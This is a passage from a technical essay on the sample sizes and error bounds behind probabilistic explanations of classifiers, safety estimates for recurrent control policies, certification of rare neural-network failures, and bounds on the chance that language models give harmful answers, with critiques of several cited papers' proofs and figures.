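For T below 1, the search has the same trouble with ties as the deletion algorithm. With T = 7/8 in the example, the check of features 1 and 3 passes only about half the time. To make ties unlikely, Subercaseaux and colleagues replace T with a threshold T*, drawn uniformly at random between T − ε and T + ε. (The interval should stay below 1. With T = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, T* exceeds 1 a quarter of the time, and then no explanation can reach it.)

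Let a be the largest error we allow in each estimate. A check gives the right answer if the estimate is within a of the true precision and T* is farther than a from it. T* comes within a of a given precision only by landing in a stretch of length 2a, and the whole interval has length 2ε, so the chance is at most a/ε. With d features, the search makes about log₂ d checks. To keep the total chance of an unlucky T* at γ, each check may have a chance of γ/log₂ d. Setting a/ε equal to this gives

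a = εγ / log₂ d.

The estimates can also miss by bad luck in the draws. Allowing each check another γ/log₂ d for this, Hoeffding's formula gives

n ≥ ln(2 log₂ d / γ) / (2a²).

Subercaseaux and colleagues say that d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 already requires a lot of computation. Here log₂ d is 8.97, so a is 0.1 × 0.01/8.97, or about 0.00011. Each check needs about 3 × 10⁸ draws, and the nine checks need 2.7 billion. At a million classifications a second, explaining one decision takes 45 minutes. Their proof gives a success probability of 1 − 3γ, so reaching 99% requires dividing γ by three. That raises the draws per check to 3.1 billion and the time to almost eight hours.

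The algorithm guarantees the user a threshold within 0.1 of T, and estimating one precision to within 0.1 takes only 185 draws at 95% confidence. But once the algorithm has drawn T*, each check must determine whether a precision is above or below exactly T*, which takes an estimate about 900 times as accurate. Raising the confidence by halving γ more than quadruples the number of draws, because γ also determines a.

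### Whether the checks need to be so accurate

This derivation has a gap. It adds up the chances for nine precisions as if the search had picked them before the algorithm drew T*. But the search closes in on T* and ends up checking the precisions just below and just above it, so T* has to avoid every precision in the interval. With 500 equally weighted features, about 13 precisions can lie between 0.6 and 0.8, which is close to nine. With a million features, there can be almost 600, although log₂ d is only 20. The published proof assumes that the search can follow only one path if all its checks are right, but the path depends on T*.

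The theorem is still true because the precision rises with each feature we fix from the sorted list until it reaches 1. This also means that finding the explanation takes far less computation. To see why the precision rises, suppose that fixing the next feature, with score s, leaves it unchanged. Then this feature never decides the output, so the other free features never put the sum in the band of width s where it would. The input's own values put the sum on the side of that band that gives the original output. From there we can reach any completion by changing one feature at a time, and no change moves the sum toward the cutoff by more than s, because the remaining scores are no higher. The sum can't cross the band without landing in it, so every completion gives the original output and the precision is already 1.

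Subercaseaux and colleagues define a successful result as an explanation that is smallest for *some* threshold between T − ε and T + ε. Suppose we keep T fixed and estimate each precision only to within ε. If the search returns the top k features, their precision is at least T − ε, and the precision of the top k − 1 is below T + ε. The precision rises between the two, so some threshold in the allowed range separates them, and for that threshold the top k features are a smallest explanation. (The precision can't be stuck at 1, because then every draw agrees and the smaller set would have passed.)

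With T = 7/8 in the five-feature example, the search returns features 1 and 3 in some runs and features 1, 3 and 4 in others. The pair is the smallest explanation for thresholds just below 7/8 and the triple is the smallest for thresholds just above, so both results satisfy the definition.

In the setting that takes 2.7 billion draws, allowing an error of 0.1 in each of the nine checks reduces the total to 3,375, or 375 per check, at 99% confidence overall. The extra draws only identify the threshold more precisely, and few loan applicants would care about the difference. The published algorithm returns T* along with the explanation, so the user learns that no smaller set reaches exactly T*. With 375 draws per check, the user learns that no smaller set reaches some threshold within 0.1 of T.

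### Counting instead of sampling

Barceló and colleagues also show that the exact precision is easy to compute if the weights are small whole numbers. We keep a table that records, for each possible sum, the share of completions that produce it. Then we add the free features one at a time. Each time, half of every entry stays where it is and half moves to the entry for that sum plus the feature's weight.

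With 500 features and weights of at most 10,000, the table has about 5 million entries, and filling it takes at most 2.5 billion additions. If we add the features in order of increasing score, we cover every set of free features that the search could test, so a single pass gives all 501 precisions. The 2.7 billion draws would take roughly 500 times as many additions, because each draw adds up as many as 500 weights.

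The hardness therefore comes from weights with many digits, since each extra digit makes the table ten times as long. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove a similar result for models that add up a separate function of each feature, provided each feature has only a few possible values. They note that less precise weights can make such models easy to explain. A bank could round its weights before using the classifier. If it rounds them only for the explanation, the precision is that of a slightly different classifier.

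For long weights, approximate methods can count knapsack selections with a bounded relative error, which also bounds the additive error. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) gives a method that uses no random draws, so it has no chance of a miss. Its running time grows roughly as d^2.4/a^1.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10¹² steps per check in the demanding setting, more than the 1.5 × 10¹¹ additions needed for sampling.

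*Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on accuracy from 1/a² to barely more than 1/a. In the same setting, 1/a is about 9,000 and 1/a² about 80 million. The method computes most of the probability by Fourier analysis and uses sampling only for small corrections. It is theoretical, and the constants in its running time may be large. It also requires the weights, whereas Hoeffding's formula works for any classifier we can run.

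### How much the size can change

Subercaseaux and colleagues assume that a user minds a longer explanation more than a slightly different threshold. A small change in the threshold can make the explanation much longer. Suppose a classifier has 10,001 features and a cutoff of 9,872. The first feature has weight 4,936 and the others have weight 1. For an input of all ones, fixing the first feature alone gives a precision of 90.15%. Reaching 95% takes 37 features, because each additional feature raises the precision by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

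With T = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, about half the runs of the published algorithm would return the single feature, and the others would return as many as 37. Two applicants with identical answers could get very different explanations, each correct for the threshold drawn in its run. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that the ratio between the sizes of the two explanations can grow almost as fast as the square root of d, however close together the thresholds are.

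The user can at least choose the direction of the error. To get an explanation no longer than the smallest one for T, we center the interval at T − ε/2 and halve its width. A bank that needs a precision of at least T centers the halved interval at T + ε/2 instead. In both cases, halving the width quadruples the number of draws.

### Other features and distributions

The algorithm handles only yes/no features. A bank can replace an applicant's income with a yes/no question for each income bracket, but answering those questions by coin flips will often put the applicant in two brackets at once. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave numerical and categorical features to future work.

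They also leave open the case in which the features are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier gives a bank account weight 3 and a guarantor weight 2, and the cutoff for approval is 5, so applicants need both. If 99% of applicants have an account and 10% have a guarantor, fixing the account gives a precision of 10% and fixing the guarantor gives 99%. The score order puts the account first because it ignores how likely a feature is to take the helpful value anyway.

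When features are independent, fixing a feature with a positive score never lowers the precision, and neither does freeing one with a negative score. Subercaseaux and colleagues use this to prove that every locally minimal explanation of a linear classifier is subset-minimal, so the deletion algorithm never stops at a set that contains a smaller explanation. It may still miss the smallest explanation overall. With weights 2, 1 and 1, a cutoff of 2 and an input of all ones, the second and third features together guarantee a "yes" and neither can be removed, but the first feature is enough by itself.

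*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) allows unequal probabilities and any classifier, but only for global explanations. Its method averages scores that can be very large when some feature values are rare. A value with probability 0.01 can produce scores between −10 and 10, and Hoeffding's formula then requires 400 times as many draws as for scores between 0 and 1.

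They use the *median of means* instead, which splits the draws into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The variance in their method is at most 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a large enough block misses (falls outside the allowed error) with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss only if at least half the block averages do. Whether a block's average misses is a 0-1 variable, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the number of misses, and 8 ln(1/δ) blocks are enough to keep the median's chance of a miss to at most δ.

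*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* also explains single decisions, but it replaces the set of features with a short weighted sum that approximates the classifier near the input. If the sum has k features, its error among inputs that match the explanation is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times its average error, where σ measures how closely the draws cluster around the input. For five features, this factor is 32 under uniform draws (σ = 0), so the bound is weak, but it falls to 1.3 at σ = 3.

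### Why decision trees are different

For a decision tree, the precision of any set of features is easy to compute, but there is no fixed order in which to add them. A feature may matter on only one branch, so its usefulness depends on which other features we have fixed.

| Classifier | Exact precision | Smallest explanation for T below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | #P-hard | fast if ε is allowed in the threshold |
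| Decision tree | fast | hard even to approximate |
| Neural network | #P-hard | hard even to approximate |

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish two kinds of tree as the number of features grows. With 10,000 features, for example, a tree of the first kind has some set of 10 features with a precision of at least 75%, while in a tree of the second kind every set of fewer than 9,990 features has a precision below 25%. Allowing a tolerance of ε in the threshold therefore does not make the search easier for trees, because the two cases remain far apart in both precision and size.

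The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to widen a small gap between two precision values. Kozachinskiy first builds trees whose best possible precision is either 7/8 or slightly less, depending on whether a hard logical puzzle has a solution. A larger tree then runs many copies of the first one on separate features and outputs "yes" if enough of the copies do. If the gap is 0.1, 1,060 copies are enough to push the best precision above 99% in one case and below 1% in the other. But the copies make the tree deeper, and its size grows faster than any polynomial. The result therefore assumes that the satisfiability problem has no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial), which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

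Arenas and colleagues identify an easier kind of tree. If every subtree shares at most a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest explanation exactly.

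## Estimating how often a recurrent control policy misbehaves

In the explanation problems, a program could draw each case by flipping coins for the free features, but for some control systems, nobody knows how to draw the right cases directly. RNN-ProVe, which Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini introduced in May 2026, estimates how often a policy with memory chooses an unsafe action. It uses a classifier to identify the right cases, and the classifier's mistakes add an error that more draws can't remove.

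### Hidden states that can and can't occur

A *policy* is a rule that picks an agent's next action. Suppose a robot has to cross a grid between opposite corners without hitting obstacles. It sees only the cells next to it, and many places look alike, so it needs to remember how it reached its current position. A *recurrent* policy is a neural network that keeps this memory in a *hidden state*, a short list of numbers that it updates after each observation. Faced with the same obstacle, the robot may turn in some hidden states and drive straight ahead in others.

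Many hidden states never arise in use. For example, if two of the numbers in a hidden state always add up to 1, the pairs that occur lie on one diagonal of a square. The network would also output an action for any other point in the square, but the robot will never be in that state, so a collision there is a false alarm. The estimate should therefore count only *reachable* hidden states, meaning those that some journey to the robot's current cell produces.

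Many verification tools compute a range for each number, which in this example gives the whole square. As Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain, such ranges typically include unreachable states, because the tools have no way to tell them from reachable ones. RNN-ProVe learns to tell them apart from examples:

1. While the policy trains, record its hidden states and the cell in which each occurs.
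2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a hidden state is reachable in a given cell.
3. Draw candidate hidden states at random from the full range and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each accepted state and count the share of unsafe actions.

### Splitting the error and the confidence

Let p be the share of reachable states that lead to an unsafe action, q the share among all states that the classifier would accept, and p̂ the share among the accepted states actually drawn. By the triangle inequality,

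|p̂ − p| ≤ |p̂ − q| + |q − p|.

The first term on the right is sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds. The second term comes from the classifier. RNN-ProVe bounds it by the classifier's error rate, measured on a *validation set* of labeled states not used to train it, plus an allowance for the sampling error in that measurement.

In the published example, the total error is 0.05 at 99.9% confidence. The classifier errs on 1% of the validation states, which leaves 0.04, and each of the two samples gets 0.02. Each also gets half of the allowed chance of a miss, 0.0005, and the union bound adds the halves. The number of draws for each sample is therefore

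n ≥ ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.02²) = ln(4000) / 0.0008,

or 10,368. Marzari and Marchesini print ln(2000) in this calculation and 10,362 as the result, but ln(2000) would give 9,502. They probably wrote down the total δ of 0.001 where the formula needs half of it. As it happens, 9,502 is enough for the validation set, because only an underestimate of the classifier's error rate can break the guarantee, so the one-sided formula applies.

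The 10,368 draws for the other sample must all be states that the classifier accepts. On the smallest grid in the experiments, it accepted about one candidate in eight, so this sample requires about 81,000 candidates.

Splitting the error evenly is best only if both kinds of draw cost the same. If a labeled state costs eight times as much as an accepted one, allowing an error of 0.0267 for the validation set and 0.0133 for the other sample lowers the total cost by a quarter. This requires 5,832 labeled states and 23,328 accepted ones. In general, the ratio of the two errors should be the cube root of the ratio of the costs. Dividing δ unevenly has less effect.

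### An error that more draws leave in place

With unlimited accepted states, the error bound in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.03. With unlimited validation states as well, it falls to 0.01, the classifier's error rate, and only a better classifier can reduce it further. On the largest navigation grid, the classifier erred on 1.64% of validation states, about twice the 0.79% violation rate that RNN-ProVe estimated there.

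The published errors for the smallest grid are 3.11 percentage points with 12,637 accepted states and 1.0 percentage point with 127,359. These figures fit the formula only if the validation set was as large as the accepted sample in both cases. Drawing ten times as many candidates while keeping the same validation set would reduce the error by less.

Surveys have the same problem when the people who answer differ from the population. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data

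* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 answers and an average error of 37 percentage points, compared with 2,700 answers and 14 points for the smaller one. For 25,000 independent draws from the right population, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.86 points with 95% confidence.

If we know how often a classifier errs in each direction, we can correct for its mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If 90% of a model's answers are right, the grader accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. Solving the equation backward recovers the 90%:

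(0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.9.

The denominator, 0.7, is *Youden's J*, a measure of the grader's quality that is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Any sampling error in the 83% is also divided by J, so a poor grader makes the corrected figure unstable.

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally good on the answers now being graded. When Fiedler had one model grade biology answers from two others, J was 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Using the same correction for two models can reverse their order. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected difference was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

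### Whether the classifier's error rate bounds the bias

RNN-ProVe's guarantee likewise holds only if the error rate on the validation set also applies to the states it samples. But the validation states were recorded during training, while the sampled states are drawn from the full range of hidden states, where reachable ones may be far less common.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of reachable states and 1% of unreachable ones, and only one candidate in 1,000 is reachable. Of 100,000 candidates, it accepts 99 of the 100 reachable ones and 999 of the 99,900 unreachable ones. So 91% of the accepted states are unreachable, even though the classifier is 99% accurate, and the estimated violation rate mostly measures behavior in states that never occur.

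The experiments use grids with finitely many observations and actions, so runs of limited length can produce only finitely many hidden states. A random point from a continuous range almost never matches one exactly, so the one in eight candidates that the classifier accepted were at best close to reachable states. That may be good enough, since a small change in the hidden state often doesn't change the action, but the guarantee doesn't cover states that are only close to reachable ones.

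Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, but recorded hidden states from the same journey are dependent because the network computes each one from the one before. If the records include hidden states from early in training, those came from a network with different weights, and the finished policy may never produce them.

Checking the classifier on the sampled states themselves would avoid the mismatch, but their true labels are unknown. Running the policy on a hidden state shows which action it picks, but not whether the state is reachable. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) have an easier task in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, because they look for regions of inputs that give a certain output and can label fresh points from a region by running the network.

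Even if the error rate does carry over, it doesn't bound the bias in the way the proof needs. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 candidates are reachable, and all of those are safe. The classifier accepts these 10,000 and, by mistake, 1,000 unreachable states that all lead to collisions. It has misclassified only 1% of the candidates, but the violation rate among accepted states is 1,000/11,000, or 9.1%, when the true rate is zero.

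The mistakes are a small share of all candidates but a larger share of the accepted ones. If e is the classifier's error rate among candidates and a is the share that it accepts, the correct bound is

|q − p| ≤ e/a,

which is exactly 9.1% in this example. (The published proof goes wrong at this step. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound |q − p| directly, but the inequality bounds only the difference between the classifier's measured and true error rates.)

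Dividing by a makes the guarantee much weaker. The total error rises from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points on the smallest grid, where a is 0.127, and from 2.6 to 17 points on the largest. Both results still depend on the validation states resembling the candidates.

### What the experiments found

Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies for each of five tasks. In the three navigation tasks, obstacles cover about 20% of the grid, and a violation is an action that leads to a collision. In the two box-pushing tasks, two agents must push a large box together, and each agent sees only the cell in front of it. A violation in these tasks is when the agents fail to push together when both are in position.

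The paper compares RNN-ProVe with two other methods. One computes the violation rate from bounds on the network and uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe to recognize reachable states. The other draws hidden states uniformly, without the classifier. The RNN-ProVe results below use a million candidates, with the published error at 99% confidence.

| Task | Computed from bounds | Without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Published error in points |
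|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.43% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | – | – | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | – | – | 1.73% | 2.12 |

The method based on bounds took 216 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next, and it didn't finish the largest within 45 minutes. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds on every task. That time can't include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data.

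The smallest grid provides the best evidence that the classifier works. There, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which states are reachable, and the method based on bounds gave 1.44%, compared with 1.43% using the classifier. So the bias was tiny, far below what the corrected bound allows. On the 8 × 8 grid, both methods relied on the classifier, so their agreement is little help in detecting its mistakes. There is no independent check for the 16 × 16 grid, where the classifier was least accurate.

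For three of the tasks, the published error is larger than the estimate, so even taken at face value, the results can't rule out a violation rate of zero. They do give upper limits, such as 3.4% for the largest grid. The 13% estimate for the 8 × 8 grid is clearly above zero, judging by the published error. The violations there were concentrated in certain cells near obstacles, although the policies had performed well in training.

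The box-pushing results raise doubt about whether the candidates were independent. Increasing the number of candidates from 100,000 to a million only doubled the number of accepted states, from 20,320 to 41,061 on the smaller grid. A fixed classifier applied to independent candidates should accept about ten times as many, as it did in the navigation tasks.

### Running the policy instead

A simpler way to get only reachable states is to run the policy many times and count the runs that go wrong. This method, *statistical model checking*, estimates a probability from random runs of a model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version in which a neural network policy chooses the actions in a simulated driving task. The method needs no classifier, and Hoeffding's formula applies directly if the runs are independent.

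The two methods measure different things, however. Suppose a robot can arrive at a cell with 100 different hidden states. One of them is safe and occurs in 999 of 1,000 visits, and the other 99 lead to a collision. The share of reachable states that are unsafe is 99%, but the robot crashes on only 0.1% of its visits. Marzari and Marchesini want the share of unsafe states, as a sign of how the policy copes with unusual histories, but an operator who wants to know how often the robot will crash needs the share of visits that end in a collision.

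Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, point out that many tools for this job use Hoeffding's formula, under Okamoto's name, and run more simulations than they need. One remedy they describe is to use part of the allowed error probability δ for a rough first estimate. To find a crash rate to within 0.005 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's formula requires 73,778 runs. Suppose instead that we first make 2,000 runs and see 28 crashes. If we use 0.01 of δ for this estimate, the exact binomial method puts the crash rate below 2.15%. With that limit and the remaining 0.04, the KL form of the bound requires 7,065 new runs, for a total of 9,065, about an eighth of Hoeffding's number.

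A simulator can also be wrong about the real world. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this bias by running some trials both on a real robot and in simulation. They average the differences and add the result to the average of a much larger set of simulations. In one version, the differences and the simulations get separate intervals, and 90% of δ goes to the differences because real trials are expensive. Under Hoeffding's formula, moving from an even split to 90/10 at 90% confidence would take 44% more simulations but 16% fewer real trials. (Badithela and colleagues use a tighter inequality.)

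For a robot arm that picks up objects, 60 real trials alone gave an interval 0.187 wide on a score from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. By the paper's count of trials saved, reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. In a test of another policy with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the 60 paired trials limited how well the simulator's bias could be measured. The simulations didn't narrow the interval at all when that policy started from positions where simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated.

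## Certifying very rare failures

Some safety requirements concern failures far rarer than a robot's collisions. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that regulators could require before anyone deploys a high-risk AI system. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images. The regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, and the developer then has to show that the network meets this limit. Levy and Perl borrow their limit of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, from aviation. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance the number of draws needed for 99% confidence.

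Here a draw is an image that scores 1 if the network fails, and the threshold T is 10⁻⁹. Only an underestimate of p can lead to a false certificate, so the one-sided formula applies. Even if no draw fails, the upper limit on p is ε, so ε can't be larger than T. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives

n ≥ ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years.

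### The zero-failure rule

A test without any failures proves much more than Hoeffding's formula suggests. If the network fails on each independent draw with probability p, it gets through n draws without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is above T, this is less than (1 − T)ⁿ. So a developer who issues the certificate only after n draws without a failure has at most a chance δ of certifying a bad network if (1 − T)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives the *zero-failure rule*:

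n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − T)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / T.

For the brake, this is about 4.6 × 10⁹ draws, which take 77 minutes at a million images a second. Hoeffding's formula divides the same logarithm by 2T² instead of T, so it requires 1/(2T) times as many draws, which is 500 million here. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is very close to 3, so as a rule of thumb, n draws without a failure put p below 3/n.

The table shows the upper limits on p at 99% confidence after a test with no failures. The exact limits come from the binomial distribution, with all of δ on the upper side.

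| Draws without a failure | Hoeffding's upper limit | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.0046 |
| 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.0000046 |
| 1 billion | 0.000048 | 0.0000000046 |

Increasing the number of draws a thousandfold divides the exact limit by a thousand, but it divides Hoeffding's limit by only about 32, the square root of a thousand. This is because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4, whereas a score with p = 10⁻⁹ has a variance of about 10⁻⁹. Chernoff's KL form avoids this problem. With no failures the estimate is 0 and KL(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the bound exp(−n·KL) is exactly (1 − p)ⁿ.

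The zero-failure test often rejects good systems. A network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, ten times better than required, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4.6 billion draws. The developer can reduce this chance of rejection to 14% by deciding in advance to accept at most one failure in 6.6 billion draws, or to 5% by accepting at most two in 8.4 billion. Deciding to accept a failure only after seeing it would break the guarantee.

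### Images, hours and hazards

Levy and Perl limit the probability of failure to 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, but each of their draws is a single image. If the camera takes 30 images a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 images, any of which could cause a failure. By the union bound, a failure probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image is low enough to meet the hourly limit. Showing this takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ images without a failure. The images must be independent, so consecutive frames from one drive can't be used.

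The developer could instead treat an hour of driving as one draw. The test then takes 4.6 billion hours, so a million cars would have to drive day and night for 192 days without a failure.

Levy and Perl also suggest dividing the limit among separate hazards, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose each hazard gets a third of the 10⁻⁹, and one hour in a thousand involves a scratched lens. The failure probability with a scratched lens can then be as high as 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. If each hazard also gets a third of δ, 17 million draws with a scratched lens are enough. But sensor noise is present all the time, so its limit is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes 17 billion draws. The split means rare hazards need fewer draws, but it doesn't reduce the total, and it works only if the developer knows how often each hazard occurs.

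### How RoMA estimates failures it has not seen

For the test itself, Levy and Perl propose two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which use far fewer draws. RoMA starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and estimates how often small random changes to it lead to a confident mistake. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe four steps:

1. Make many random variations of the image, changing each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.
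2. Run the network on each variation and record its highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Test whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply the *Box–Cox transformation*, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ and picks the λ that makes the result look most normal. If the new scores fail the test too, return no result.
4. Fit a normal distribution and calculate how much of it lies above the cutoff for a confident mistake, such as 60%.

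In one example, the scores have a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The cutoff is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

A 0-1 draw records only whether the network failed, but RoMA also uses how close each score came to the cutoff. If the scores often come close, failures are probably fairly common, even if none has occurred yet. Levy and Katz developed RoMA because they considered plain Monte Carlo infeasible for very rare failures.

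Assuming that the scores are normal allows far fewer draws. If they are, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a cutoff six standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 draws determine this distance well enough to estimate the failure probability to within about a factor of five. The zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion draws because it does not assume normality.

However, the highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the draws contain no evidence about the shape of the distribution near the cutoff. Suppose one variation in 100,000 falls in a region where the network classifies the road as empty with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 variations misses this region with probability 99%. A normal distribution may then fit the observed scores perfectly and give an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹, when the true probability is 10⁻⁵.

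Levy and Katz argue that the normality test prevents this kind of error. But passing the test means only that 1,000 scores showed no clear departure from a normal distribution. Confidence scores can't be exactly normal, since they lie between 0 and 1.

Many images also fail the test. Levy and Katz tried RoMA on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Without the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normal scores. With it, RoMA returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. The remaining images have no score, so an average over the results excludes them.

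### What Hoeffding's inequality covers in gRoMA

RoMA scores a network's behavior around a single image, but a certificate has to cover every image the camera might take. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) therefore draws random images from a category, runs RoMA on each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of this average.

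The inequality limits the difference between the average score in the sample and the average over the whole category, but not the difference between an image's score and the true probability that RoMA is meant to estimate. If the fitted normal distributions make the network look one percentage point too reliable on every image, the average is also one point too high, however many images the evaluator draws. That error is ten million times the failure probability that the brake is allowed. The inequality also doesn't account for mistakes by RNN-ProVe's classifier.

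Even if the evaluator could score each image without error, the number of images needed would still be an obstacle. Suppose the network fails on every variation of two images in a billion and never fails on the rest. Its failure probability is then twice the limit, but the evaluator must draw 2.3 billion images to have a 99% chance of getting one of the bad ones.

The gRoMA experiments used 100 images per category and an error margin of 0.05. Each score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. With that range, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a larger error at 2exp(−0.5), or 121%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz instead used a range of five standard deviations on either side, calculated from the observed scores, and reported chances below 0.16% for every category and below 0.0005% for several.

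These figures depend on another normality assumption, and the inequality requires a range that holds for every possible score. For example, suppose 6% of a category's images always fail and the others never do. A sample of 100 has a 0.2% chance of containing none of the failing images. In that case the observed standard deviation is zero, so the method gives a perfect average with no chance of error, although the true average is six points lower.

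The average also leaves out images that the network already gets wrong. In the experiments, the network misclassified 6.3% of the test images before they were altered, yet the category scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. For an emergency brake, missing a pedestrian in the original image is surely a failure, but Levy and Perl's procedure also draws only correctly classified images.

### Evidence for RoMA, and its stated limits

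Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method that splits the input space into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The exact method finished within 24 hours on six small networks, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results. In the two cases with the largest errors, RoMA underestimated the failure rate by about a point.

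Levy and Perl cite this comparison as confirmation that statistical methods are accurate enough for critical systems. But the true failure rates in it ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the failure rate is 50%, but the comparison can't show whether RoMA can distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁵. The exact method timed out on every aircraft collision-avoidance network, where failures seemed to be rarer, so RoMA's estimates of 0.8% to 2.8% could not be checked against it.

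Levy and Perl acknowledge many of these limits. They say the proofs "break down" if the scores are not normal, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic region, so an unsafe system may be certified. They call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers may have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. They present the brake as a proof of concept and leave tests on a real system to future work.

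Levy and Perl suggest several remedies for scores that aren't normal, one of which is to change the set of disturbances until the scores become normal. For instance, a developer whose language model fails the normality test with typing errors could test it with similar words instead. Levy and Perl want the certificate to list what it leaves out, but users will still make typing errors, which the certificate wouldn't cover. The zero-failure rule still applies to the original disturbances when the scores aren't normal, but it takes many more draws.

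### Harmful answers from language models

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it the next time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. Each draw is one answer, which a separate program labels as harmful or harmless.

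They first calculate exact binomial intervals from ordinary draws. If none of the n answers is harmful, the lower limit is zero, because the data fit p = 0 perfectly, and the upper limit is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). In their experiments, each method could generate only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per setting, enough for 11 to 95 complete answers. The upper limits at 95% confidence ranged from 0.038 to 0.284. Someone who plans from the start to report only an upper limit can use δ instead of δ/2, which lowers the limit for 12 answers from 0.26 to 0.22.

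Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower limit without drawing answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. If a model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and then names a forbidden chemical with probability 0.02, that branch has a probability of 0.00002. They count every continuation of a harmful partial answer as harmful, so the search can stop exploring that branch and add its whole probability to the total.

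No answer belongs to two of these branches, so their total probability is a lower bound on p. The bound holds with certainty and needs no δ because it involves no random draws. The search uses patterns in the network's internal activity to choose branches that look both likely and harmful. If it chooses poorly, it finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still valid. The method needs the model's token probabilities, whereas ordinary draws need only its answers.

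The lower bounds are extremely small. For a request about the ingredients of an explosive, the highest lower bound for the small model Llama 3.2 3B was 6 × 10⁻⁷, while ordinary draws in the same setting gave an upper bound of 0.049. Harmful answers are therefore possible, but their probability could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000. For a similar request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the highest lower bound was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

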